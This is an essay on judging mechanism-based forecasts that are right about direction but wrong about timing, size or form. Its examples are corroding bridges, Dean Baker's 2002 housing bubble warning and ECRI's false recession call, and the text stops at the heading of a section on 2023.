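# Right About Direction, Wrong About Timing or Form: Judging Forecasts Based on Mechanisms

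## What a mechanism-based forecast claims

In a mechanism-based forecast, the forecaster identifies a causal process, works out which direction it pushes, and predicts the resulting change. For example, a forecaster might argue that house prices will fall because they have risen faster than rents, or that the ozone layer will thin because chlorine destroys ozone. Economists, engineers, atmospheric chemists and people who write about the future of artificial intelligence all make forecasts this way.

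Mechanism-based forecasts are hard to grade because they can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Some early warnings of the US housing bubble came years before prices fell. Some recession forecasts cited a plausible cause, but no recession followed. Chemists who correctly expected ozone loss did not foresee the hole over Antarctica. Calling each forecast right or wrong leaves out most of what is interesting about it, so it helps to separate its claims before grading it.

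### Mechanism, trend and base rate

Philosophers of science have defined mechanisms in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition as arguably the earliest. Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour because its parts interact according to direct causal laws. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses arrangement in space and time, so an explanation has to show which parts do what, where, and in what order. Other people can therefore check each step a forecaster proposes between present conditions and the predicted change, though the order of the steps doesn't establish when the change will happen.

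In a concrete bridge, for example, salt from the road or the sea works its way through the concrete until enough chloride reaches the steel bars to start rust. Rust takes up more room than the iron did, so it cracks the concrete and breaks pieces off. The bars keep thinning, and the structure weakens. *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (Gao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) divides this process into three periods: the time until corrosion starts, the time from then until cracking, and the time until the damage reaches a limit state, where the structure no longer meets its requirements. An engineer can make a mechanism-based forecast by measuring the depth of concrete over the bars, the chloride in it and the speed of corrosion, then using those measurements to estimate how many years each period will last.

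The same engineer could ignore the rust and project the past forward. Gao and colleagues reproduce a curve that analysts fitted to the inspection ratings of 2,601 bridges in Illinois. For bridge decks it is

$$\text{rating} = 8.96 - 0.201\,T + 0.00672\,T^2 - 0.0000967\,T^3$$

where *T* is the bridge's age in years. A new deck starts near 9. Engineers typically take a rating of 3 as the end of a bridge's service life, and the curve gets there at about 52 years. Nothing in the formula refers to salt or steel. It also fits loosely: age accounts for about 44% of the variation in deck ratings, so plenty of decks lie well off the curve.

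A base rate is how often events of a given kind occur, regardless of what anyone forecasts. If, for illustration, one bridge in 5,000 fails in an ordinary year, then someone who knows only that a structure is a bridge, and not even its age, should give it a one in 5,000 chance of failing next year.

In practice people mix these methods. *Forecasting data and methods*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, has an example in which hourly electricity demand in a hot region depends on temperature, the strength of the economy, population and the time of day, plus an error term for whatever the model leaves out. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos call this an explanatory model. It reflects a real mechanism, since heat makes people switch on air conditioning, but a forecaster can estimate the effect from old data without having thought about air conditioners.

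A mechanism lets a forecaster predict a break with the past. Someone extrapolating from a series that has only risen has no reason to expect a fall, and the base rate of bridge failure is the same for a rusted bridge as for a sound one. But a forecast based on a mechanism depends on a causal story with several parts that can go wrong separately.

### Six claims in one warning

Suppose an engineer inspects a road bridge and reports that salt water is corroding the main beams under the east span. The engineer predicts that unless the city repairs the beams, the span will lose a third of its strength within five years and sag until the city has to close it to lorries. The report contains six claims.

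| Claim | What the engineer asserts | How it can fail while others hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Salt water is corroding the beams | The span is weakening, but from fatigue cracks under heavy traffic |
| Direction | The span is getting weaker | The rust is real, but a lighter road deck more than makes up for the lost steel |
| Size | It will lose a third of its strength | It loses a tenth, and lorries go on crossing |
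| Date | Within five years | The loss takes twelve |
| Form | The east span sags and the city closes it to lorries | A beam snaps with no sagging beforehand |
| Conditions | Nobody repairs the beams | The city repairs them in the second year |

Direction is which way things will move, without a date or a size. Form is where the change happens, through which pathway, in what pattern and with what consequences. The two are easy to confuse. "The bridge will fail" gives a direction, but it could describe either a slow sag that ends in a weight limit or a sudden collapse at rush hour, which call for quite different precautions.

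Unlike the other five claims, the conditions state when the forecast applies. If they don't hold, the outcome doesn't test the forecast. The Illinois analysts left out bridges whose ratings had suddenly risen, so their curve gives the service life of a bridge that nobody maintains. If a city repairs its bridge and the bridge lasts longer than the curve predicts, that doesn't show the curve was wrong.

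A forecast can be right on some of these claims and wrong on others, as the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh shows. It fell into a park on 28 January 2022. According to *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), clogged drains let water run down the legs and collect there with debris. The damp kept the steel from forming the layer of rust that normally protects it, and a plate on the southwest leg corroded until it gave way. The NTSB (2023) found that every inspection report from 2005 onwards recorded corrosion of the legs, the last of them four months before the collapse. The inspectors were right about the cause and the direction, and the condition also held, because the city did not act on their repeated calls for repair. An NTSB engineer quoted in WITF's *Fern Hollow Bridge collapse should never have happened, officials say* (2024) thought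 that proper maintenance would have given the bridge many more years. The assessments of size and form were less accurate. The NTSB's list of contributing causes included incorrect calculations of the load the bridge could carry and an incomplete list of the members whose failure could bring it down.

Before the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people, inspectors had worried about its beams, corrosion and cracks, as MPR News reported in *Why did no one ever look at the gusset plates?* (2008). Gusset plates hold the members of a truss together at the joints, and engineers assumed that they were the strongest part. The designers had made some of them half an inch thick where they needed an inch. The NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) attributes the failure to those plates, the weight added by earlier modifications, and the traffic and construction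 materials on the bridge that afternoon. The NTSB also examined corrosion and existing cracks and concluded that neither played a role. Anyone who had predicted in 2006 that rust would soon bring the bridge down would have seemed vindicated but been wrong about the cause. A mechanism-based forecast is therefore vindicated only if there is good evidence that the stated mechanism produced the event.

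Riccardo Morandi's warning about the viaduct he designed in Genoa is the most famous of this kind and the easiest to overrate. He examined the viaduct in 1979, when it was twelve years old, and stood by its design. In the abstract of *The long-term behaviour of viaducts subjected to heavy traffic* (1979), he described the structural behaviour as entirely normal but expressed unease about the effect of the local air on the concrete. Sea wind and steelworks fumes were attacking it, and he expected that "sooner or later, maybe in a few years" someone would have to strip the rust and seal the surfaces, as ITV News reported in *Italy bridge designer warned in 1979 of corrosion risk* (2018).

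Part of the bridge fell on 14 August 2018, killing 43 people. Experts in the court case blamed corrosion high up in one of the stays, the concrete-clad steel ties that held up the road at pier 9. ipcm's *The corrosion of the Morandi Bridge* (2021) reports their finding and the motorway operator's objection that the remaining steel was amply strong. A Genoa court convicted 32 people in July 2026, according to Isaac Holmberg's Deutsche Welle news report *Italy* (2026). Morandi deserves credit for the cause and the direction. By 1981 he was also asking for X-ray checks of the steel in the stays, which came close to identifying where the bridge failed. But in 1979 he forecast only that the bridge would need treatment, and later readers have added the forecast of a collapse.

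### Dates as probabilities

A probability distribution over dates is a better forecast than "within five years", because no engineer believes that an event is possible in year five but impossible in year six. The distribution divides 100% among the periods in which the event might happen and leaves a share for "never". An engineer might give 40% to the first five years, 35% to years six to ten, 15% to years eleven to twenty, and 10% to later or never.

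From this one can work out the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet:

$$\text{hazard} = \frac{\text{probability that the event falls in this period}}{\text{probability that it had not happened before this period}}$$

The same arithmetic applies to the example's longer periods. At the outset the engineer gives years six to ten a 35% chance. If the span is still in service after year five, 60% of the original probability remains, so the chance for the next five years becomes 35/60, or 58%. It rises without any new information about the steel because the engineer expects damage to build up. Other processes have a constant hazard. At 5% a year, an event has about a 60% chance of not having happened after ten years, and if it hasn't happened by then, it is no more likely in the eleventh year than it was in the first.

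*FedAvg-Based CTMC Hazard Model for Federated Bridge Deterioration Assessment* (2026) shows how causes can enter such a rate. In this model a part of a bridge is in good condition, has minor damage or needs repair, and it can only get worse. The hazard of each step downwards is

$$\lambda = \exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{age} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{distance from the sea} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{deck area})$$

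with each measurement put on a common scale. Because of the exponential, every factor multiplies the hazard. If the coefficient on age were 0.7, each extra unit of age would roughly double it.

This suggests that many mechanism-based forecasts can be read modestly. The base rate describes bridges in general, and the mechanism is a reason to think this bridge has a higher hazard. Suppose corrosion makes failure twenty times as likely as the illustrative one in 5,000. The hazard is then one in 250 a year, and the bridge still has a 96% chance of standing after ten years. The engineer can therefore be right that corrosion greatly raises the risk, even though the bridge will probably not fail in the next decade.

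### Late, soon, different, or not yet

A forecast of this kind can have four outcomes besides being plainly right. The event may come late, as when the city closes the span in year twelve, seven years after the engineer said it would.

A predicted failure may come sooner than forecast. According to Morandi's account in ipcm, air corroded through a set of coated steel plates on the Genoa viaduct in just over five years, and engineers had to replace them with stainless steel. People seldom blame a forecaster when a failure comes early, because it makes the warning look more justified. But for a city that has budgeted repairs for year five, a failure in year two is worse than one that comes later than forecast.

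The event may also take another form, as when the beam snaps without sagging. Whether that counts as the forecast event depends on how precisely the engineer described it.

If the event has not occurred when the five years are up, the dated forecast is a false alarm, but the claim about the cause is still open. The corrosion may be real but slow, someone may have cleared the drains and so removed a condition of the forecast, or the beams may have been sound all along. Someone looking from the road could not distinguish these cases.

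Waiting does provide some evidence. Suppose a council starts out giving equal credence to the engineer and to a rival who insists that the steel is sound and the bridge will give no trouble for decades. Five quiet years had a 60% chance on the engineer's distribution and close to 100% on the rival's, so the council's confidence in the engineer should drop from 50% to about 38%. After ten quiet years it should be 20%, and after twenty about 9%. This is a slow way to judge the forecast, and an inspector with a drill could get better evidence in an afternoon. The council can make these updates only because the engineer committed to a distribution. A forecast of trouble "sooner or later" would have told the council very little, and no number of quiet years would have counted against it.

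Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts readily accepted that history had nearly gone another way when this protected their own forecasts. They could then argue that the predicted outcome almost occurred, so they were almost right. His later book *Expert Political Judgment*, as CXO Advisory summarises it, lists "off on timing" among the standard defences, along with the close call and bad luck. Such a defence is sometimes true. An engineer who found real corrosion but misjudged its speed knew something that a colleague who saw no rust did not. Giving no credit after a missed date would ignore that knowledge, but overlooking missed dates would let anyone with a plausible cause keep waiting and never be wrong. Judging these forecasts therefore requires deciding how much credit a forecaster earns for being right about one claim and wrong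 about another.

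## Wrong about when: early warnings of the US housing bubble

Dean Baker's August 2002 warning about US house prices is a good case for judging a forecast that came early. Baker, co-director of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank in Washington, gave a cause, a range of sizes and a list of consequences, but prices didn't start falling for almost four years. His paper is easier to grade than most early warnings because he put numbers on what would follow. He wasn't quite the first to raise the alarm. Bartlett (2009), in *Who Saw The Housing Bubble Coming?*, lists a *Forbes* article from September 2001 and a June 2002 report by Ed Leamer of UCLA, who also compared prices with rents.

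### Prices, rents and the case for a bubble

Baker (2002), in *The Run-Up in Home Prices*, used the OFHEO index, a government house price index that tracks repeat sales of the same houses. Between 1995 and 2002, the index rose nearly 30% more than consumer prices, while rents outpaced consumer prices by just under 10%. Baker argued that house prices and rents should move together, because landlords who pay more for a house try to charge more rent, and tenants with cheap rents are less eager to buy. House prices had also outpaced rents in the late 1970s and late 1980s, and both times they later fell relative to rents. Rents looked unlikely to catch up in 2002 because 9.1% of rental homes were empty, the highest share since the Census Bureau began counting in 1960, and rent inflation had slowed from 4.6% to 2.6% within a year.

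Baker then considered the other explanations. Incomes had grown, but median family income rose only 2.3% a year from 1993 to 2000. From 1947 to 1973 it had risen more than 3.1% a year, yet housing became only modestly more expensive relative to other goods. Demographic trends suggested weaker demand. The baby boomers had increased demand in the 1970s and early 1980s, when housing went from 17.4% to 25.2% of consumer spending, but by 2002 they were approaching retirement. Even during that earlier period, rents rose more slowly than prices in general because builders kept up with demand.

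Low interest rates were the hardest explanation for high house prices to dismiss. Mortgage rates were at their lowest since the 1960s, but Baker argued that buyers should care about the rate after inflation, which he put at 4.5% in 1993 and just under 5.3% in mid-2002. He acknowledged that the 2002 figure would drop to 3.9% if buyers expected inflation to rise to 2.5%, which makes the comparison less decisive. He also argued that if low rates did explain the prices, prices would fall when rates rose, and he expected rates to rise soon.

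The remaining explanation was that people were paying more for houses because they expected prices to keep rising, and this could not go on forever. Baker reached this diagnosis by elimination, so anyone could challenge it by finding an explanation he had missed or dismissed too quickly.

### The forecasts and the outcome

Baker worked out two scenarios. In the larger one, prices would fall 22%, closing the whole gap between prices and rents, part of which dated from the 1980s. In the smaller one, prices would fall 11%, closing half the gap. American homes were worth about $12 trillion, so a 22% fall would erase $2.6 trillion of housing wealth. He assumed that households spend six cents a year less for every dollar of housing wealth they lose, so this would reduce annual consumption by about $158 billion.

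| | Baker's forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House prices | Down 11% to 22% | Down 27% or 35% from the 2006 peak, depending on the index |
| Housing wealth | $1.3 to $2.6 trillion lost | Very roughly $5 to $6 trillion |
| Home building | Down by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points of GDP | Down by about 4 points, from over 6% of GDP to about 2.5% |
| Consumption | $80 to $160 billion a year lower | It fell during the recession, but housing was only one of the causes |
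| Unemployment | Up about 1.5 points in the larger scenario | From 5% in December 2007 to 10% in October 2009 |
| Mortgage defaults | A surge | About one mortgage in seven in arrears or foreclosure by early 2010 |
| Financial system | Serious stress | The panic of 2008 |

The two price figures come from two versions of S&P's Case-Shiller national index, which also tracks repeat sales of the same houses. In the current monthly version, prices peaked in July 2006 and fell 27.4% to a trough in February 2012, according to S&P Global's *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller Index Reports Annual Gain in October 2025* (2025). In the older quarterly version, from FRED's *S&P CoreLogic Case-Shiller U.S. National Home Price Index (DISCONTINUED)*, they peaked in the second quarter of 2006 and fell 34.6% by the first quarter of 2012. The wealth figure comes from raising Baker's $12 trillion of housing by about 50%,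 the price gain between his paper and the peak, and then applying both falls. The building, unemployment and mortgage figures are rounded from the standard official and industry series.

Baker was right about direction in every row of the table, and where the outcome is clear enough to compare, it was worse than his larger scenario. Some of the difference comes from the delay. The bubble grew a great deal before it collapsed, and Baker had written that such growth would make the collapse hurt more.

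Baker did badly on timing. His paper has no date for the collapse, but he expected house prices to follow rents "in the months ahead", first rising more slowly and later falling in real terms. Price growth sped up instead. Annual growth in the current index was 9.8% in 2003, 13.7% in 2004 and 13.5% in 2005, according to Global Property Guide's *United States House Price Index / Monthly (National)*. Prices peaked three years and eleven months after the paper and reached their low nine and a half years after it.

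Baker acted on his own forecast. The Christian Science Monitor's *The dangers of falling home prices*, from April 2005, reports that he had sold his Washington flat about two years earlier, for three times what he paid, and was renting while he waited for the crash. The show notes to Walker's *Housing Bubble Week*, a podcast interview with Baker, date the sale to 2004. The *Monitor* article also says that he had spoken of a stock market bubble in 1997, three years before it burst. A reader who knew this in 2002 might have expected house prices to rise for three more years and been nearly right, though one earlier case is weak evidence for adjusting a forecast. Baker's timing was much more precise by 2006. Walker lists a paper of his from that year called *Recession Looms for the U.S. Economy in 2007*, and the recession began in December 2007.

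### Did prices ever fall below their 2002 level by that much?

Measuring the fall in prices from the 2006 peak can make an early forecast look more accurate than it was. In August 2002 Baker said houses were already overpriced enough for prices to fall 11% to 22%. If prices rise by half and then fall by a third, they return to their original level, and someone who bought in August 2002 has no loss. A stricter test is whether prices ever fell 11% below their level when he published.

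In dollars, house prices fell little or not at all below their level when Baker's paper came out. The older quarterly index fell from 126.13 in the third quarter of 2002 to 124.21 at its lowest, in the first quarter of 2012, a drop of 1.5%. That drop may be seasonal, since it compares a summer with a winter and houses tend to sell for more in summer. *Real House Prices and Price-to-Rent Ratio at late '90s Levels* (2012), a post on the blog Calculated Risk, used seasonally adjusted figures and found prices back at their level of late 2002, which was slightly after Baker's paper. On the current monthly index, prices never fell back to their 2002 level. Global Property Guide's yearly changes, multiplied together, put the index at the end of 2011 about 7% above its level at the end of 2002.

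Inflation changes the answer. The consumer price index was 180.7 in August 2002, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)*, and by February 2012 it had reached 227.7. On the older house price index, the ratio of real prices at the trough to real prices when Baker published is therefore

$$\frac{124.21 / 126.13}{227.7 / 180.7} = \frac{0.985}{1.260} \approx 0.78$$

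which is a fall of 22%, the top of Baker's range. The same calculation with the current index, using Global Property Guide's inflation-adjusted changes, gives a fall of about 13%, near the bottom of it.

| | Older quarterly index | Current monthly index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest point against 2002, in dollars | 1.5% below | Never below |
| Lowest point against 2002, after inflation | About 22% below | About 13% below |

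So the price forecast came true in real terms, but nine years late and only briefly. On the current index, real prices were at least 11% below their third-quarter 2002 level for just three quarters, from the third quarter of 2011 to the first quarter of 2012. By the end of 2013 they had returned to their level when Baker published.

It is fairer to judge his forecast in real terms. He expected house prices to fall after inflation, "and possibly in nominal terms", until they were back near their old level relative to rents. By that measure he did well. Calculated Risk found that by early 2012 the ratio of prices to rents had returned to its level of late 1998, which undid most of the divergence he had measured. However, he used the OFHEO index, which showed a much smaller boom than Case-Shiller, so these tests don't quite match the way he measured prices.

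The forecast of defaults, though, required house prices to fall in dollars. A mortgage is a debt in dollars, so inflation that lowers the real value of a house also lowers the real value of the loan. Most households that bought in 2002 and never borrowed more would still have owed less than their houses were worth in 2012. Those that owed more than their houses were worth had typically bought or refinanced nearer the peak. Much of the damage Baker predicted therefore involved loans made after his forecast.

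### What the other side had

The Joint Center for Housing Studies at Harvard argued in 2003 that the housing market was sound. Baker (2003) replied to each of its four points in *An Analysis of The Harvard Center's Case Against the Housing Bubble*. The Center noted that incomes had kept pace with house prices from 1991 to 2001, growing about 4.3% a year while prices grew 4.5%. Baker answered that richer families buy better houses, which doesn't explain why the same house would cost more. The Center also expected 1.2 million new households a year, but Baker pointed out that builders were adding more than 1.8 million homes a year.

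The Center argued from the base rate that house prices seldom fall in dollars and that after a boom they usually just lag behind inflation for a while. Bartlett reports that in February 2004 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, relied on the same record when it denied that there was a bubble and noted that national prices hadn't fallen since the Great Depression. Baker replied that nothing like the run-up since 1995 had happened before either, so the record contained no comparable cases. He was right, and reasoning from a mechanism had its clearest advantage here, because the base rate came from markets in which prices had never moved so far from rents.

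Baker was wrong on the last point, interest rates. The Center expected rates to stay low. Baker thought it virtually certain that they would be much higher in two or three years, and cited a Congressional Budget Office projection that ten-year government bonds would yield an average of 5.7% from 2005 to 2008. The actual average was a little over 4.3%, about the same as the yield when he wrote. The Federal Reserve raised short-term rates substantially, but the rise in long-term rates that he expected to end the boom never came.

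Karl Case and Robert Shiller, after whom the Case-Shiller house price index is named, were more hesitant than their later reputation suggests. *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010), by Gerardi, Foote and Willen, describes how the two halves of their 2003 paper for the Brookings Institution supported different conclusions. The first half compared house prices with incomes and other fundamentals by state from 1985 to 2002. Prices tracked incomes in most states, and only eight, nearly all coastal, showed large swings. For the second half, Case and Shiller surveyed recent buyers in four areas, including Boston and Milwaukee. More than 90% expected prices to rise over the next several years. Average expectations for the next ten years ran from 11.7% a year in Milwaukee to 15.7% in the San Francisco area. At those rates, prices would triple in Milwaukee and more than quadruple in the San Francisco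 area. (John Quigley, who commented on the paper, suspected that people hadn't understood compound interest.) Case and Shiller concluded that elements of a speculative bubble existed "in some cities".

Gerardi and his co-authors, who worked at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, wanted to know why so few people in the market had listened to the pessimists. They found that the pessimists were a small minority among economists, that serious researchers were on the other side, and that most specialists declined to judge. Their best example of a serious optimist is a 2005 paper by Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai, who objected to comparing rents with prices at all. A tenant's rent should match an owner's yearly cost, and that cost depends on much besides the price. As a share of the price they wrote it as

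$$\mu = r + \omega - \tau(r_m + \omega) + \delta - g + \gamma$$

Here *r* is the risk-free interest rate, *ω* is property tax, *τ* is the tax rate at which owners deduct mortgage interest *r*ₘ and property tax, *δ* is maintenance, *g* is the expected gain in the home's value and *γ* is a premium for risk. If owning and renting cost the same, the ratio of price to annual rent equals 1/*μ*. A fall in *μ* from 5% to 4% therefore raises the justified price from 20 to 25 times annual rent, a 25% increase, without any bubble.

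If buyers expect large gains, *g* is high and the formula can justify almost any price. Himmelberg and his colleagues avoided this problem by fixing *g* at each city's average over 25 years. They still found that in most of 46 metropolitan areas, the cost of owning in 2004, relative to rents, was close to or below its long-run average. McCarthy and Peach, economists at the New York Fed, reached a similar view using a different method. They calculated that falling interest rates between 1990 and 2003, together with income growth, had raised the largest mortgage a median family could get by 130%.

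This was a better answer to Baker than Harvard's. Its weakness is that it justifies 2004 prices by 2004 interest rates, so it explains why people could pay those prices but is much less reassuring about later ones. Long-term rates did not jump, yet prices fell anyway. That counts against the optimists, whose fundamentals should have held prices up, and against Baker's fallback argument that rising rates would bring prices down.

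Gerardi and colleagues also rely on the principle from finance that if houses were clearly overpriced, investors would have bet against them and prices would have dropped at once. Houses are hard to bet against, and theorists have shown how bubbles can last under such conditions. Even so, the principle made economists wary. Davis, Lehnert and Martin found that annual rents were at a record low of 3.5% of house prices at the end of 2006, compared with a norm of about 5%. They wrote that prices might fall 3% a year if the ratio returned to normal by mid-2012. On the current index, prices fell nearly 6% a year from the end of 2006 to the end of 2011.

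Two investors, John Paulson and Paolo Pellegrini, came closer on the size of the fall. They made a fortune betting against risky mortgages in 2006, having noticed that real house prices rose 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000 and over 7% a year afterwards. Prices would have to fall almost 40% to return to the earlier trend. Gerardi and colleagues remark that this logic would have earned zero in an undergraduate finance exam. Real prices then fell about 35% on the current index. Their estimate came from a trend and required no explanation of why prices had risen above it, so an accurate number isn't proof that the forecaster understood the cause.

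The strongest later challenge to the pure bubble story comes from house prices after 2012. FRED's *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller U.S. National Home Price Index (CSUSHPINSA)* stood at 336.7 in August 2026, 82% above its 2006 peak. CalculatedRisk Newsletter put it about 10% above the peak after inflation. In *The 2000s Housing Cycle with 2020 Hindsight*, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Adam Guren and Timothy McQuade treat the whole episode as a boom, a bust and a rebound. They found that long-run features of cities, such as incomes, amenities and limits on building, predict both how much prices grew from 1997 to 2019 and how sharply they swung during that time. In their model, a real improvement sets off the boom and buyers become too optimistic about it. When buyers correct their expectations, foreclosures push prices below their long-run level, and a recovery follows.

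If that is right, Baker identified a real overshoot but was too quick to rule out fundamental causes. At the end of 2025, real prices were about 46% above the level he had called inflated. This comparison is somewhat unfair to him, because he judged prices relative to rents, and rents have risen too. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with his claim that no other credible theory existed.

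### What the warnings missed about form

Baker expected trouble in the financial system to come from defaults. Falling prices would leave owners owing more than their homes were worth, many would stop paying, and banks would take the losses. All of this happened. But lenders had sold a large share of the riskiest mortgages, and Wall Street firms had packaged them into securities that banks and funds around the world bought, often with money borrowed for days or weeks. When homeowners defaulted, the short-term lenders couldn't tell which banks and funds had the losses, so they stopped renewing the loans.

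These were bank runs, though the creditors who ran were mostly other institutions. The runs began in August 2007 in the market for short-term company debt, brought down Bear Stearns in March 2008 and hit Lehman Brothers that September, after which investors rushed to pull money out of money market funds. Baker estimated the jobs that would be lost from less building and spending, but he didn't account for bank runs. This is probably one reason his larger scenario had unemployment rising by one and a half percentage points, when it actually rose by five.

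Paul Kasriel of Northern Trust, a Chicago bank, came closer in July 2004. Bartlett recounts that Kasriel noted about 60% of banks' earning assets were tied to mortgages, twice the share in 1986. He argued that a housing bust could cripple the banks, and that cutting interest rates might then do little good because the Federal Reserve works through banks. This explained well why the slump would be hard to fight, but it concerned what banks owned, and the panic started with how they and other firms had borrowed.

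Location was another part of the form that people misjudged. In August 2005 Paul Krugman argued in the *New York Times* that bubbles could start only on the crowded coasts, where zoning and lack of land make it hard to build, and that builders in the middle of the country would meet the demand. But some of the wildest price swings came in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land and were building fast. Gerardi and colleagues found that how easily a city can add housing accounted for only about 42% of the variation in price growth from 1995 to 2005, even after they left out the cities where building is easiest. Baker had been more careful, warning that a national fall would be much steeper in some regions but that it was not simple to predict which.

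Other forecasters expected a different crisis. The United States was importing far more than it exported and borrowing the difference from abroad. Nouriel Roubini and Brad Setser warned in 2005 that foreign central banks might soon stop lending, which would make the dollar plunge and American interest rates jump. Baker's 2002 paper gave a milder version, in which the dollar was a third bubble alongside shares and housing. He thought the dollar's fall was inevitable and partly welcome, since it would help exporters. But he calculated that a 10% rise in import prices would add 1.5 percentage points to inflation and might push interest rates up.

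The dollar did drift down for several years, but in the panic of autumn 2008 it rose, and the interest rate on US government debt fell, because frightened investors wanted dollars more than anything else. Someone who had warned of a crash caused by foreign borrowing had predicted the opposite moves, but could still look prescient because the deficits were real and a crisis did begin in the United States. Baker, by contrast, named in his main warning the market where the trouble started and several of the steps that followed.

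### Bezemer's list

Much of the reputation of Baker and others who gave warnings rests on a list that Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, published in 2009 in *"No One Saw This Coming"*. Bezemer wanted to refute the excuse in his title. He named twelve people, including Baker, Shiller, Roubini, the British economist Wynne Godley, the Australian economist Steve Keen and the American broker Peter Schiff. He included only people who had explained how they reached their view, linked a property crash to a recession, made their forecast in public and attached some timing to it.

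These tests are sensible, and they exclude people who only claimed afterwards to have known. But "some timing" is easy to satisfy, and none of the tests requires the forecaster to have got the form right. Schiff expected the dollar to collapse. Keen's warning was about Australia, which came through the crisis without a recession by the usual definition of two quarters of shrinking output. Bezemer also searched after the event for people who had been right about it. He did not count those who had met the same four tests for a crash that never came, so the list can't be used to estimate how often such warnings succeed. It does show that some people had published their reasons before the event. Baker himself is listed for a recession forecast he made in 2006, when house prices had already stopped rising.

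## Early or false: recession calls that failed

Bezemer left out forecasts of slumps that never came, and recession forecasters have made plenty of them. These are easy to identify because the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) lists the months in which US economic activity peaked and a recession began. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy. The list has one peak in December 2007 and the next in February 2020, with none since. Two of the best-known recession calls of recent decades fall in the periods without a peak.

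### The recession of 2011, 2012 or 2013

The Economic Cycle Research Institute (ECRI) forecasts recessions from leading indexes, which combine statistics that usually turn down before the economy does. It warned its clients on 21 September 2011, and the public on 30 September, that the United States was tipping into a new recession that policy makers could not prevent. Mish reprints the announcement in *"Too Soon to Fret" Says ECRI, No Recession on Horizon*. ECRI wrote that dozens of its indexes were behaving as they had just before earlier recessions, and that it had called the last three recessions without a false alarm.

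The announcement had no start date, but Lakshman Achuthan, ECRI's co-founder and spokesman, gave several over the next few years.

| When ECRI spoke | When the recession began or would begin |
| --- | --- |
| 30 September 2011 | "Now", or at some point in the third or fourth quarter of 2011 |
| December 2011 | The fourth quarter of 2011 or the first half of 2012 |
| November 2012 | Around July 2012 |
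| Early 2014 | No new start date, but an "epicenter" between October 2012 and March 2013 |
| May 2015 | There was no recession |

The first two rows come from interviews transcribed in *ECRI recession call* (New Deal democrat, 2013) on the call's second anniversary. In the December interview, Achuthan set a fair test. If no recession had started by the middle of 2012, he said, "then we're wrong", though nobody would know for about a year. The delay was reasonable, since statisticians revise economic data for years and NBER often announces a peak long after it has passed.

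In November 2012, ECRI announced that the recession had already started. It pointed out that three of the four main indicators for dating recessions (production, income and sales) had peaked in July, while employment was still rising (quoted in McCurdy 2012). A few months of decline in three series was some evidence of a recession, but the series recovered. By early 2014, Achuthan was relying on revisions to the data. He told Business Insider, in *In Hindsight, It Appears The US Economy Was In Recession*, that the economy had grown at an annual rate of only 0.6% over the winter of 2012–13, and that later data could easily turn this negative.

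In July 2012 the website Credit Writedowns defended Achuthan against the charge of changing his story. A reader then sent in the September 2011 interview, and the next day the site's *Where Achuthan does explicitly say the recession would begin* conceded that he had given a date, that it had passed, and that the call looked like a false alarm. ECRI didn't call it a false alarm until almost three years later. *ECRI Admits Incorrect Recession Call* (Calculated Risk, 2015) quotes the admission and gives ECRI credit for making it. According to Advisor Perspectives' *ECRI Recession Watch* (2014), by the end of 2014 unemployment had dropped from 9.0% to 5.8% since the call, and the S&P 500 share index had risen 79%.

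ECRI was right that growth would slow. Achuthan could fairly say that twelve-month growth had fallen to rates not seen outside a recession in half a century. In one interview, a sympathetic television host told him he had "nailed the vector", meaning the direction. But a recession requires activity to shrink, so forecasting one means predicting the size of the slowdown as well as its direction, and ECRI was wrong about the size.

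This recession call also had a mechanism behind it. Banerji and Achuthan (2012) argued in *The Yo Yo Years* that American growth had been weaker in each successive expansion, so ordinary swings would cause more recessions. A swing of three percentage points either way never takes growth below 1% if it averages 4% a year, but can take it to −1% if it averages 2%. They noted that recessions could become rarer again if trend growth rose or the swings got smaller.

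ECRI later said that the swings had got smaller. According to Validea's *How Fracking And The Fed Staved Off A Recession*, ECRI still held that the economy had entered a "window of vulnerability" in autumn 2011, when any outside shock could have tipped it into recession. In ECRI's account, no shock came because the fracking boom had steadied oil prices and central banks had calmed the stock market. This explanation deserves some credit, since ECRI had said in 2012 that smaller swings could allow the economy to avoid a recession. But its main evidence is that ECRI's own index of the US economy fluctuated very little in those years. A recession would have made that index fluctuate a lot, so to that extent the explanation only restates that there was no recession. The calm in oil prices is better evidence because ECRI could measure it separately. The claim that no shock came is also doubtful,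 because the euro area was in a debt crisis and a recession.

The bigger problem is that ECRI had called the recession inescapable in 2011. After the forecast failed, it made the much weaker claim that the economy was vulnerable and needed a shock to tip it into recession. Advisor Perspectives instead credits the Federal Reserve with preventing a recession. On the day ECRI alerted its clients, the Fed announced that it would buy long-term bonds to lower long-term interest rates, and it started a larger programme a year later. If these programmes prevented a recession, ECRI was wrong to say that policy makers could do nothing.

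The claim of a clean record was also doubtful. In December 2007, when the previous recession started, ECRI judged that the weakness was not widespread or lasting enough for a recession, and it didn't call one until late March 2008. New Deal democrat, who admired ECRI's methods, thought it had mistaken a brief dip for something longer in 2011, during Congress's debt-ceiling fight. He also worried that as long as ECRI defended the old call, it would miss the start of the next recession.

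### Why so many people expected a recession in 2023

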